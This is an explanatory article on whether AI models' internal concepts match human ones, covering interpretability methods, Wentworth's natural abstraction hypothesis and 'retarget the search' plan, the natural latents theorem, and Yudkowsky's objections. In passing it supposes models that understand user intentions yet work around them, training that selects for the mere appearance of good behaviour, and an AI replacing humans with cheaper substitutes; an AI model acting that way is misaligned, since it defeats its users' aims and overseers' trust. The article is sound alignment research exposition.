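# Whether an AI model's internal concepts match the human concepts they appear to represent

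## What it would mean for an internal concept to match a human one

Whether an AI model's internal concepts match human concepts is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A neural network learns its concepts in training instead of having them written in by hand, and researchers then look inside it for patterns that seem to stand for familiar things, such as coffee, sadness, or what a user wants. A human concept here is the category or quantity people have in mind when they use a word, including how they would judge cases they have not met yet. An internal concept is a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) that carries information about some category and that later computation uses. The two can be different concepts even if they agree on everything anyone has checked.

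Whether an AI's concepts match human ones matters in practice because some people plan to rely on the match. The simplest such plan is "Just Retarget the Search", which the alignment researcher John Wentworth described in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. The AI would then have an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. Wentworth also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the model, which takes in a goal and returns a plan, and which would work just as well on a different goal.

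Given both, developers find the internal concept that corresponds to the chosen target, find the search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. The main advantage Wentworth claims is that setting the goal directly eliminates the inner alignment problem, the danger that training leaves a model with some goal other than the one its developers trained it towards.

Wentworth thought that finding the target would probably be more like writing it out in the AI's own "concept-language" than choosing one of its existing concepts. Some targets will be easier to write than others, and he guessed that user intention would be easier than human values. Developers would probably have to retarget repeatedly during training, because they could end up with a misaligned AI if they waited. The most important caveat here is that he did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence,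 since aiming one at not quite the right target is "game over". He wanted a target that fails gracefully, which the plan does not supply.

The assumption about search has also been criticised. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems that matter will work this way. He argued that search takes a lot of computation compared with specialised rules of thumb, and that a model that weighs ten candidate plans owes most of its competence to whatever proposed them. Wentworth replied that a general search can make its own rules of thumb. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes straight-line distance a usable guide for any start and finish. Shah granted that such a design was plausible, but still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to their training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* provides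 a little evidence on today's models. It studied Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that internal planning ability grows with size on simple tasks. For instance, a model that has settled on the word "accountant" will write "an" before it rather than "a". This kind of planning is still far from a search process with a slot for the goal.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, the median plan is still to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then retarget the search to it.

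### How researchers look for concepts inside a model

A language model processes text in small pieces through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each list has about 4,000 numbers. We can picture each list as a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions, and then describe how far the point lies along any direction in that space.

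Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. In the best-known example, from older word models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that concepts combine by adding their directions, and that the distance along a direction gives the concept's intensity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports good support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but also counterexamples in some models to the claim that all do.

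A feature is, loosely, one such meaningful direction, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfactory formal definition. The single entries in the list, the neurons, mostly aren't features, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes this mainly to superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

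A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. They collect activations from, say, a thousand passages about diamonds and a thousand about other things, and fit a regression that separates the two sets. The concept comes from the researchers, who chose and labelled the passages. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not whether the model uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

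In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running and observe how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) rates this among the most direct ways to tell whether a feature influences behaviour or only accompanies it.

Sparse autoencoders are for finding features without deciding in advance which ones to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes in an activation $x$, passes it through a very wide middle layer, and tries to rebuild it as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each weighted by how active its unit is, $f_i$. In the version that the AI company Anthropic used, training minimises roughly

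$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|,\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i d_i .$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many units active at once, so the network learns to represent each activation with a few directions from a large dictionary. Training doesn't specify what those directions mean. Usually a second language model labels each unit after reading the passages that activate it.

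Even large dictionaries leave things out. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million units, which the company itself said was orders of magnitude short of a complete set (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-unit dictionary, performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So a concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model.

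### Three grades of match

Suppose these tools find a pattern that someone labels "diamond", but the pattern tracks clear, hard, sparkling stones. To a gemmologist, a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four neighbours.

In the weakest sense, two concepts match if they agree on the examples tested. Suppose a jeweller sells diamonds, rubies, pearls and opals. The lattice concept and the sparkle concept sort this stock in exactly the same way, so a probe trained on it could reach perfect accuracy and be an equally good probe for either concept. Adding more gems of the same four kinds would not distinguish the two concepts.

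Ronge and colleagues found a case of this while trying to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", mostly fit its label. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese (though it missed "ristretto" and "portafilter"), and it was more active the closer a sentence came to the subject of coffee. Another feature, in a later layer, was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". Either kind of feature would be active on text about cafés, so distinguishing them requires text with words like "coffin".

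A stricter standard requires two concepts to agree on every case that could arise, so a single disagreement shows that they are different. The two diamond concepts disagree about cubic zirconia, a synthetic crystal of zirconium dioxide that jewellers sell as imitation diamond. It is clear, fairly hard and sparkly, but contains no carbon. They also disagree about the black, opaque diamonds used in drill bits, which have the diamond lattice but don't sparkle.

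Nobody can check every possible case, and most will never come up. A developer needs a faithful match, meaning that the internal concept and the human concept agree on every case that will matter in use, including cases that optimization brings about. Those last cases make the standard demanding. A jeweller might never stock zirconia, but a system whose goal is to fill a vault with whatever its sparkle concept covers has good reason to manufacture it, because it is cheaper than diamond. People may also disagree about a new case, and then there is no single human verdict for the model to match. For example, a laboratory-grown diamond has the right lattice, but some buyers will insist that it isn't a real diamond.

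The strictest standard is that the internal concept has the same role in the model's reasoning and choices that the human concept has in a person's. A pattern could pick out carbon lattices without error and still have no effect on what the model writes. The model might use other patterns to decide what to write about price, hardness and burning, and this one might be a by-product. Ronge and colleagues borrow a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the part the concept plays in the output. Their good coffee feature met both conditions. Turning the feature up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and turning it down made the model avoid coffee where it would otherwise have mentioned it.

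How well a feature's activations match a concept is a poor guide to whether the feature can steer the model. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research on their own, several agents found features that separated the test passages almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably. The model may still use the others, because steering is a crude intervention. The failures included garbled text and broken formatting, which may only mean that the steering was too strong.

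Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise version of "same role". Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a simpler model of the reasoning one hopes to find in it, for instance a gemmologist's. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ (reaching in and setting some value by hand) into interventions on $H$. The reasoning in $H$ describes the network if

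$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in the permitted set. In words: tamper with the network, let it run and translate the result, and you get what you would have got by tampering with the simple model in the corresponding way. The two then agree about what would happen if things were otherwise, as well as about what does happen.

To test a model's concept of diamond, one could run the model on a sentence about a zirconia ring, copy in the "diamond" pattern from a sentence about a diamond ring, and ask what the stone is worth and whether it would burn in hot enough oxygen. A gemmologist who came to believe that the stone was a diamond would give a higher price and also say that it would burn. If only the model's answer about price changes, the pattern is closer to "expensive stone".

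A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows a problem with the definition. A circuit takes four binary inputs. One gate checks whether the first two are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and the output records whether those two results agree. In a second circuit, one gate compares the first two inputs, another computes the final answer from all four, and the output copies that answer. The circuits give the same output for all sixteen possible inputs, yet no gate in the second compares the last two, so matching outputs do not show that two systems work the same way internally. But the missing comparison can be worked out from the second circuit's two gates, so a translation that is allowed to combine them will count the circuit as containing the concept. Geiger and colleagues recognise that looser rules for translation may admit too many claims about what a system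 represents. A sufficiently flexible probe has the same weakness, since it can compute a concept that the model itself never computes.

### Three ways to fail, and a separate question

When the pattern labelled "diamond" lights up for zirconia, at least three different things may have gone wrong.

A model may lack a concept, such as that of a carbon lattice, because it has never needed to distinguish carbon lattices from anything else. Developers then have to define the concept using the concepts the model does have. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) gives an example in which the goal is to keep at least one human alive, but the AI has no concept of a human, only "feathers" and "bipedal". The developers could write "featherless biped", but a plucked chicken fits that description, as in the old story about Plato, so they would have to add "and not a chicken".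 The fewer of our concepts the AI shares, the longer the description gets, and each added clause could be wrong. This is what Wentworth's remark about writing the target in the AI's own language means in practice.

Or the model may have a distorted version of the human concept. It has a single concept that governs what it writes about diamonds and roughly matches the human one, but the boundary is in the wrong place. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Better interpretability tools would not fix this, because they would accurately show a distorted concept. The model needs different training, with examples of zirconia or, for the classifiers, photos of fish without anglers' fingers.

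The remaining possibility is that the model has the right concept but the researchers picked out a correlate, a concept that agrees with the intended one on ordinary cases and differs from it elsewhere. A model that has read chemistry textbooks may well represent both the lattice and the sparkle. If the researchers trained their probe on the jeweller's stock, their examples didn't distinguish the two, and the probe may have settled on whichever was easier to read. In that case the researchers need better examples and don't need to change the model.

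The three can look identical from the outside. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that was also strongly active on a photographer's exposure settings. They could not tell whether the feature combines several human concepts or whether the automatic label was wrong. A concept can also seem absent when it isn't. Sharkey and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders that generally had no good unit for refusing a harmful request when trained on ordinary pretraining text, but did have one when trained on text formatted as chat. Anyone who had looked only at the first set might have concluded that the model lacked the concept, when in fact the autoencoders had failed to capture it. The same review also allows that, when no unit fits, the model may not organize information around the concept researchers are looking for.

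A model can have a concept that matches the human one without caring about it, in the sense of choosing actions because they bring about more of the thing. A jewel thief can have exactly the gemmologist's concept of a diamond, and use it the same way to reason about which stones are real, but want to do different things with them. Likewise, a model could represent a user's intentions faithfully and use that knowledge to get round them. In Wentworth's plan, the rewiring makes the model care about the concept, which must already match the human one. Answering questions about human values well is therefore some evidence that a model has the concept, but very little evidence that it will act on it. Bad behaviour also does not show that the model lacks the concept.

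## The case that networks learn the concepts people use

Wentworth's plan works only if the model already contains the target concept, or at least the pieces needed to express it. He expects this because he thinks the physical world leads any predictor with limited resources, whether or not it is a neural network, to keep roughly the same summaries that people keep.

### Why most detail drops out

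In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth begins with a predictor that has no limits. Suppose a computer simulates a forest molecule by molecule. It can predict anything the trees will do, because a tree's molecules contain all the information about it. But the simulation has no variable for "tree". To find the trees in it, someone would need a rule for which molecules make up a tree, and that rule would be hard to write. Wentworth calls the rule the embedding of "tree" in the model. So a model can predict perfectly without having the concept in a form that developers could use as a target.

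Networks that learn only to predict often have a very simple embedding of "tree", such as a single neuron or a direction in the activations of a few neurons. This happens with a fair variety of architectures and datasets, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees rather than in networks. Most detail about a tree is irrelevant to anything far away. The exact position of a molecule in the bark affects the air beside it, but the air's random motion drowns out that effect long before it reaches an observer across the field. Only a little information gets through, such as the tree's height and rough shape. Wentworth calls a summary of the information that is relevant far away an abstraction, and he calls the abstraction natural if the summary doesn't depend much on what exactly "far away" means.

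The simulation can track every detail, so it doesn't need a summary. A network with a few thousand numbers per layer has to leave almost everything out, and it loses the least by dropping details that noise would have wiped out anyway. People have limited capacity too, so they should end up keeping much the same information. The argument depends on this limit, because a machine with enough memory to follow individual molecules would have less use for the concept of a tree. Wentworth applied the argument only to systems of "the foreseeable future".

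*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which sets out Wentworth's plan for testing the hypothesis, adds a reason from physics. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about where they started grows with each collision, until nobody can predict where a given ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. After a while, those three numbers are the only useful information left about the starting state, which is why the ideal gas law needs so few variables.

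Wentworth described a more general result in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on a podcast about alignment research. He calls it the telephone theorem, and it applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, an object inside a series of nested shells can influence anything outside a shell only through that shell. Far enough out, the only information about the object that still matters is information that passes from shell to shell with arbitrarily little loss. The rest fades, like the message in the children's game of telephone. His example was the water bottle on his table. It contained something like a mole of particles, but six numbers were enough to describe its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

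### Three claims in one

Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant to distant parts of the world fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

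Convergence could hold without human-compatibility. Cassiopeia is a good human concept, but its stars lie at very different distances from Earth and have little to do with one another. An astronomer in another part of the galaxy would have no reason to group them. If most human concepts were like Cassiopeia, the world might still abstract well and other minds might still agree on how to abstract it, but human-compatibility would be false. Retargeting needs both convergence and human-compatibility to hold, including for the particular concept that developers want to use.

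Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility to be empirical claims. To test them, he proposed simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating which information about one part is relevant to distant parts, and checking whether the result is small and whether a person would recognise it. The direct calculation takes far too much computation, so the project had to start by finding faster algorithms. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence, guided by experiments that train networks on simulated worlds with known abstractions and then look for those abstractions inside the networks. Ideally, the project would produce a measuring tool that researchers could apply to any environment to get a list of the concepts in it.

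The best everyday evidence is how quickly children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth compared this with learning by brute force. If an image contains about a million bits, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible images, and someone with no prior idea of what an apple might be would need a label for roughly every one. The baby must therefore start with a short list of things that a word could refer to, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions explain the list. Fast word learning shows that people share such a list, but because the baby and the adult teaching the word both have human brains, it is much weaker evidence that a machine with a different design would share it too.

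### From trees to human values

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that human values can be a natural abstraction even though evolution put them together from rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He argues that trees are just as messy inside, but "tree" is still natural because it summarises the information about one tree that is relevant to distant trees. He thinks "human" should be natural in the same way, and treats values as one component of the information in "human", much as branching pattern is one component of the information in "tree". In 2020, he thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would learn a simple embedding of human values.

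The step from trees to values is the weakest part of this argument, because a person's values are often harder to observe than a tree's branching pattern. Wentworth later explained in a forum comment that the 70% was for the hypothesis together with the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. That claim is narrower than the one in the essay. He was less sure that human values are themselves natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. If they aren't, an AI could know exactly what pain, freedom and friendship are but have no simple variable for how people weigh them against one another.

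Even if an AI has a concept of human values, something has to make it act on that concept. Alignment by default is the possibility that ordinary training will do this. Developers first train a network to predict, then train it further on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for human values, since they also reflect how the developers collected them. But if the network already has a simple variable for human values, it can score well by using that variable as a proxy for the data.

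This needs data good enough that human values are the obvious thing for the network to use, but noisy enough that the network doesn't learn to predict the data-collection process instead. Wentworth conceded that no such level of quality may exist. Given a simple embedding, he put the chance of alignment by this route at 10 to 20%. Counting every step, his overall estimate for the path was about 10% in the near term and perhaps 5% over the long run. The failure he most expected was that developers would try different training objectives and keep whichever systems seemed to behave well, which would select for the appearance of good behavior. He therefore thought that the model would probably contain the concept but that ordinary training would probably not aim the model at it, which is the problem retargeting is meant to solve.

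In 2024, he was still fairly confident in the hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he gave a 10 to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, is basically right that advanced AIs will think in alien concepts where it matters. This doesn't revise his 70% estimate, which was about human values in particular. If natural abstraction basically fails, he thinks a 99% probability of doom is reasonable, because neither "do what I mean" nor human values could be translated faithfully into the AI's terms.

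### When one agent's concept must have a translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in the 1970s that two theories can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. If so, even an AI that predicted the world just as we do might use none of our concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives further conditions that guarantee one model's concepts can be translated into another's.

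Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models cover two parts of it, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two regions of a tank of gas. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity the agent infers rather than observes, such as temperature. Latent variables represent concepts here. Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ could be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever latent Bob uses, hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of $\Lambda_B$ could work out $\Lambda_A$.

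Both agents have to respect one condition, called mediation. A latent must account for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have to do with each other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

For example, suppose someone rolls a die 1,000 times without knowing how it is weighted. The first 500 rolls help them predict the last 500, but only because those rolls are evidence about the weighting. If they already knew the weighting, the first 500 rolls wouldn't improve their prediction, so the weighting mediates between the two batches.

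Alice's latent can also satisfy a stricter condition, redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, after seeing $X_1$. In a photo of a bicycle with a red frame, any small patch of the frame shows the colour, so the colour is redundant across those patches.

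A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region don't help you predict the motions in a distant one.

The main theorem is that a latent that mediates always determines a latent that is redundant. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. Alice can calculate hers from $X_1$ with some function $f_1$, or from $X_2$ with some function $f_2$, and the two answers always agree. Because Bob's latent mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But two quantities that are always equal can only be independent if neither varies, because otherwise learning one would tell you the other. So each value of Bob's latent allows only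 one value of Alice's, which means hers is a function of his.

Natural latents are also the only ones with a guaranteed translation, unless we know something more about Bob. To guarantee a translation, Alice's latent must be a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could choose $\Lambda_B=X_1$, which mediates trivially because once $X_1$ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally choose $\Lambda_B=X_2$, so it must also be a function of $X_2$. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

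Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If mediation is off by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{red}$, then someone who knows the mediating latent has at most $\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch, which is the side that came up more often. She can nearly always work out the first batch's median from the second batch. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Mediation holds exactly, so anyone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

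This is a partial answer to Quine. Models that make identical predictions can still differ internally, and Bob's model can contain any number of variables that Alice's lacks. But if Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure it is a function of whatever Bob uses to explain the same two parts of the world, however strange the rest of his model is. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they are the same concept.

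### A copy with errors

An invented example, not from Wentworth and Lorell's paper, shows how much redundancy matters. A vault contains a stone that is equally likely to be diamond or zirconia. Let the bit $S$ indicate which it is. $X_1$ is the stone, which has the value $S$ and its own private noise, such as scratches. $X_2$ is the page about the stone in the vault's ledger, which contains a copy of $S$ and its own private noise, such as ink blots.

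If the clerk never makes mistakes, $S$ is a natural latent. Alice can find out what the stone is by examining it or by reading the page, and once someone knows what it is, the scratches don't help them predict the blots. Any latent Bob uses to explain the correlation between stones and pages must contain $S$.

Now suppose the clerk writes down the wrong kind of stone 10% of the time, at random. Alice's latent is still $S$, what the stone is. Bob's is the copy $C$, what the ledger lists it as. Both latents mediate. Given $S$, only the stone's scratches remain uncertain, and they have nothing to do with the page. Given $C$, only the page's blots remain uncertain, and they have nothing to do with the stone. Alice and Bob also make identical predictions: both expect a diamond with a "diamond" entry 45% of the time, a diamond with a "zirconia" entry 5% of the time, and so on. But $S$ and $C$ differ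 for one stone in ten, and no record of stones and pages, however long, could give evidence for one model over the other.

The theorem doesn't apply because $S$ is no longer redundant. The stone still determines it, but the page leaves an uncertainty of

$$H(S\mid X_2)=-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.469\ \text{bits}.$$

The approximate theorem would allow an uncertainty of up to twice 0.469, or 0.938 bits, and $S$ contains only one bit, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If the clerk is wrong only 1% of the time, the redundancy error falls to 0.081 bits and the theorem becomes useful again, but Alice and Bob still disagree about one stone in a hundred.

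All these errors are averages over the situations that Alice and Bob expect. A faithful match needs agreement on the cases that matter in use, which could all be rare. For instance, if Bob wanted more diamonds, he could get them with a pen.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist, even approximately. An exact one requires a quantity that can be calculated from either part with the same result and that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. We can judge roughly which concepts qualify by asking where we could find the information needed to determine them. The lattice of a diamond is the same in every piece of the crystal, so the gemmologist's concept looks promising. The price depends on buyers, so we couldn't determine it from the crystal alone.

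A user's intention is somewhere in between. The request, earlier messages and the user's reaction to the result all provide evidence of it, but each is noisy. Pooling this evidence should help. In the die example, Wentworth and Lorell get a much better bound by treating the rolls as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations. Similarly, many messages might reveal an intention that one message leaves unclear. But pooling only removes errors that are independent of one another. If users consistently fail to mention something they care about, pooling their messages won't reveal it.

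Another open question is whether trained networks represent the natural latents that do exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why they might, but no proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Good performance alone doesn't guarantee this. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pointed out that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt the results, and behave optimally with what looks like noise in between. He expects the useful structure to arise because training tends to find solutions that still work after small changes to the parameters or the data. When the interviewer asked which agents would converge, he replied that the mathematics did not yet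 address that.

The encrypted system also shows how weak "is a function of" can be. Bob's latent might be a scrambled version of $X_1$. Alice's latent would still be a function of it, as the theorem requires, but computing that function would involve breaking the code. The molecule-by-molecule forest raises the same difficulty. The theorem only guarantees that the information is present, but later computation has to use that information for it to count as an internal concept.

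The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they can differ about everything else. An AI that knows more physics than we do could therefore still agree with us about the contents of a vault. But a better predictor will sometimes disagree with us about the things we want it to act on, and the guarantee doesn't cover those cases. The paper also doesn't show that human values are natural latents over any two parts of the world. Wentworth's reasons for thinking they are remain the informal ones from 2020.

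### Objections to the mathematics

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of this programme, after checking with Wentworth that they had understood it. They thought some version of the hypothesis was plausible, but that the theorems supported much less of it than his writing suggested. Wentworth agreed with much of this.

Critics pointed out that the telephone theorem describes what happens infinitely far away, whereas people use abstractions for things across the room. Wentworth accepted this and later said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem is an improvement because it works for just two parts of the world and has explicit error bounds. He also accepted that he had been too quick to assume that information that survives over long distances must be small, since every copy of a long novel preserves the whole text.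 The telephone theorem shows which information survives but not how much of it there is, so abstractability needs separate evidence. The critics also complained that the results had nothing to do with how a mind encodes its abstractions. Wentworth agreed, and the encrypted system shows that the problem remains.

He rejected the objection that the definitions depend too much on the choice of variables. The example of the clerk who never makes mistakes illustrates the objection. If an agent divided up the world differently, $X_1$ could include both the stone and its ledger entry, and $X_2$ only the ink blots. The two parts would be unrelated, and since the blots give no information about what the stone is made of, $S$ would no longer be redundant. The natural latent would disappear even though nothing in the vault had changed.

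Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Things interact with their neighbours, and an agent's senses receive information about one place at a time, so no sensible agent would use variables that mix several distant patches of space. One of the critics wasn't persuaded. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, and the centre of mass depends on every particle at once. The 2025 paper doesn't settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Locality probably gives the right division for objects like stones and ledgers, but the right division is harder to identify for a user's intention, which has no location.

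Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to do so. Wentworth answered that he had done some small experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that it is easy to measure the wrong thing before the theory is right. That is a fair reason for delay, but *Natural Latents* doesn't report any experiments on trained networks either. One explanation is that few people work on this. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers do, including others developing their own formal theories of concepts, such as Sam Eisenstat with "Condensation".

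### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

A more philosophical objection is that abstractions depend on the observer at least as much as on the world. A bridge player and a blackjack player can use the same pack of cards and have equally good eyesight and memories, but only the bridge player needs the concept of a suit, because the blackjack player only needs the value of each card. If different goals can make this much difference between two people, there may be little reason to expect a person and an AI to share concepts. Differences in senses and memory should make agreement even less likely.

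Wentworth grants that different agents will use different concepts. He thinks an environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and which ones an agent learns depends on its data and needs. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they saw it. He made a similar point in the AXRP interview about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Observers on different sides would learn different things about the house, but both signals exist, and either observer could walk round and pick up the other one.

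Goals should also have less influence on the concepts used by agents that act on a large scale. In the same interview, Wentworth argued that an agent can change things far away only through information that is preserved over that distance, so it will have to use the same few variables as everyone else, whatever its goals. The card players are a poor guide to this because all their cards are within reach.

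This is a reasonable defence of the idea that the set of abstractions belongs to the world, but it makes retargeting less certain to work. If each agent learns only part of the set, the AI's part may not include the concept developers want. The best reason to expect that it will is that people are part of the environment. A blackjack player who had to bet on a bridge game would need to keep track of suits. Wentworth agrees that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because anyone who wants to predict those agents then has to know it. Language models spend most of their training predicting what people write, so even concepts like Cassiopeia are useful for them to learn. Such concepts would be much less useful to an AI that learned mostly by acting on the physical world.

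## The case that an advanced AI's concepts will differ where it matters

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The 33rd was that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. He called the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought that what goes on inside GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was very unlikely to translate well into anything a person could follow, even if researchers could read it.

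Taken literally, this claim is too strong for current language models. The coffee feature in Llama 3.1 is a small part of what the model computes, and "coffee" is a reasonable translation of it. But even if Yudkowsky is wrong about coffee, he could be right about whichever concept developers choose as a target, and he has since made a version of the claim that allows for this.

### What a bad translation would cost

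In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if human concepts could not be faithfully translated into an AI's own. Developers could not use human values or "do what I mean" as targets. An AI with the goal of keeping "humans" around would also apply its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that takes fewer resources to maintain and that we wouldn't call human. Interpretability tools would find only rough correlates of human concepts.

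Wentworth said that this was an exaggeration. In such a world, he would actually expect a faithful translation to exist but to be very long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the AI. As a rough illustration, picking one unit out of Anthropic's 34-million-unit dictionary takes about 25 bits, or 25 yes-or-no answers. A definition that combined 10,000 of those units would take about 250,000 bits. Retargeting therefore needs a concept with a short description in the model's own terms, and developers must be able to find it.

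Naturalness, like length, may be a matter of degree. *Reply To*, a forum post answering the complaint that there are too many natural abstractions, proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently. If so, a model could contain human values as one of a great many concepts, with nothing to make them stand out.

### Yudkowsky's graded claim

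Replying to Wentworth in the comments, Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected some overlap with human concepts in those used purely to predict the natural world, and less in concepts about actions and what things can be used for. He gave no example of the latter, but "handle" might be one, since a handle is something to grip and a system that acts by sending network requests has no hands. He expected the least overlap in what he called reflective concepts.

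A former researcher at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered him as the more optimistic of the two about translating concepts. Yudkowsky had thought that AI developers would probably solve the problem along the way, because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. The gemmologist's concept of a diamond is therefore not the kind he worries about most.

Martin Randall, another commenter, noted that this is far from number 33. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind, because Yudkowsky had never been very happy with the 2022 list and may have been more careful in conversation. The graded claim is easier to defend than the original. It also threatens Wentworth's plan more directly, because the differences it predicts are in the concepts that developers would want as targets, and most of what examples like trees and gases could show is consistent with it.

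### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky calls a concept reflective if its boundary depends at some step on the thinker's own internals and not only on facts about the environment. His example was "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy for someone depends on what that person's brain can do without much effort, but people tend to talk as if easiness were a property of the proof. An AI may have nothing like effort. It might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them, or only by whether it can predict them, and have no category that corresponds to "easy". Yudkowsky added that this particular notion might be general enough to map onto one of the AI's concepts.

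When Eli Tyre, another participant, asked for more examples, someone offered "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't. Randall disputed "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while Randall would say they had, because the two give different weight to religion and law. So even between people, the boundary of an apparently ordinary concept can depend on who is using it.

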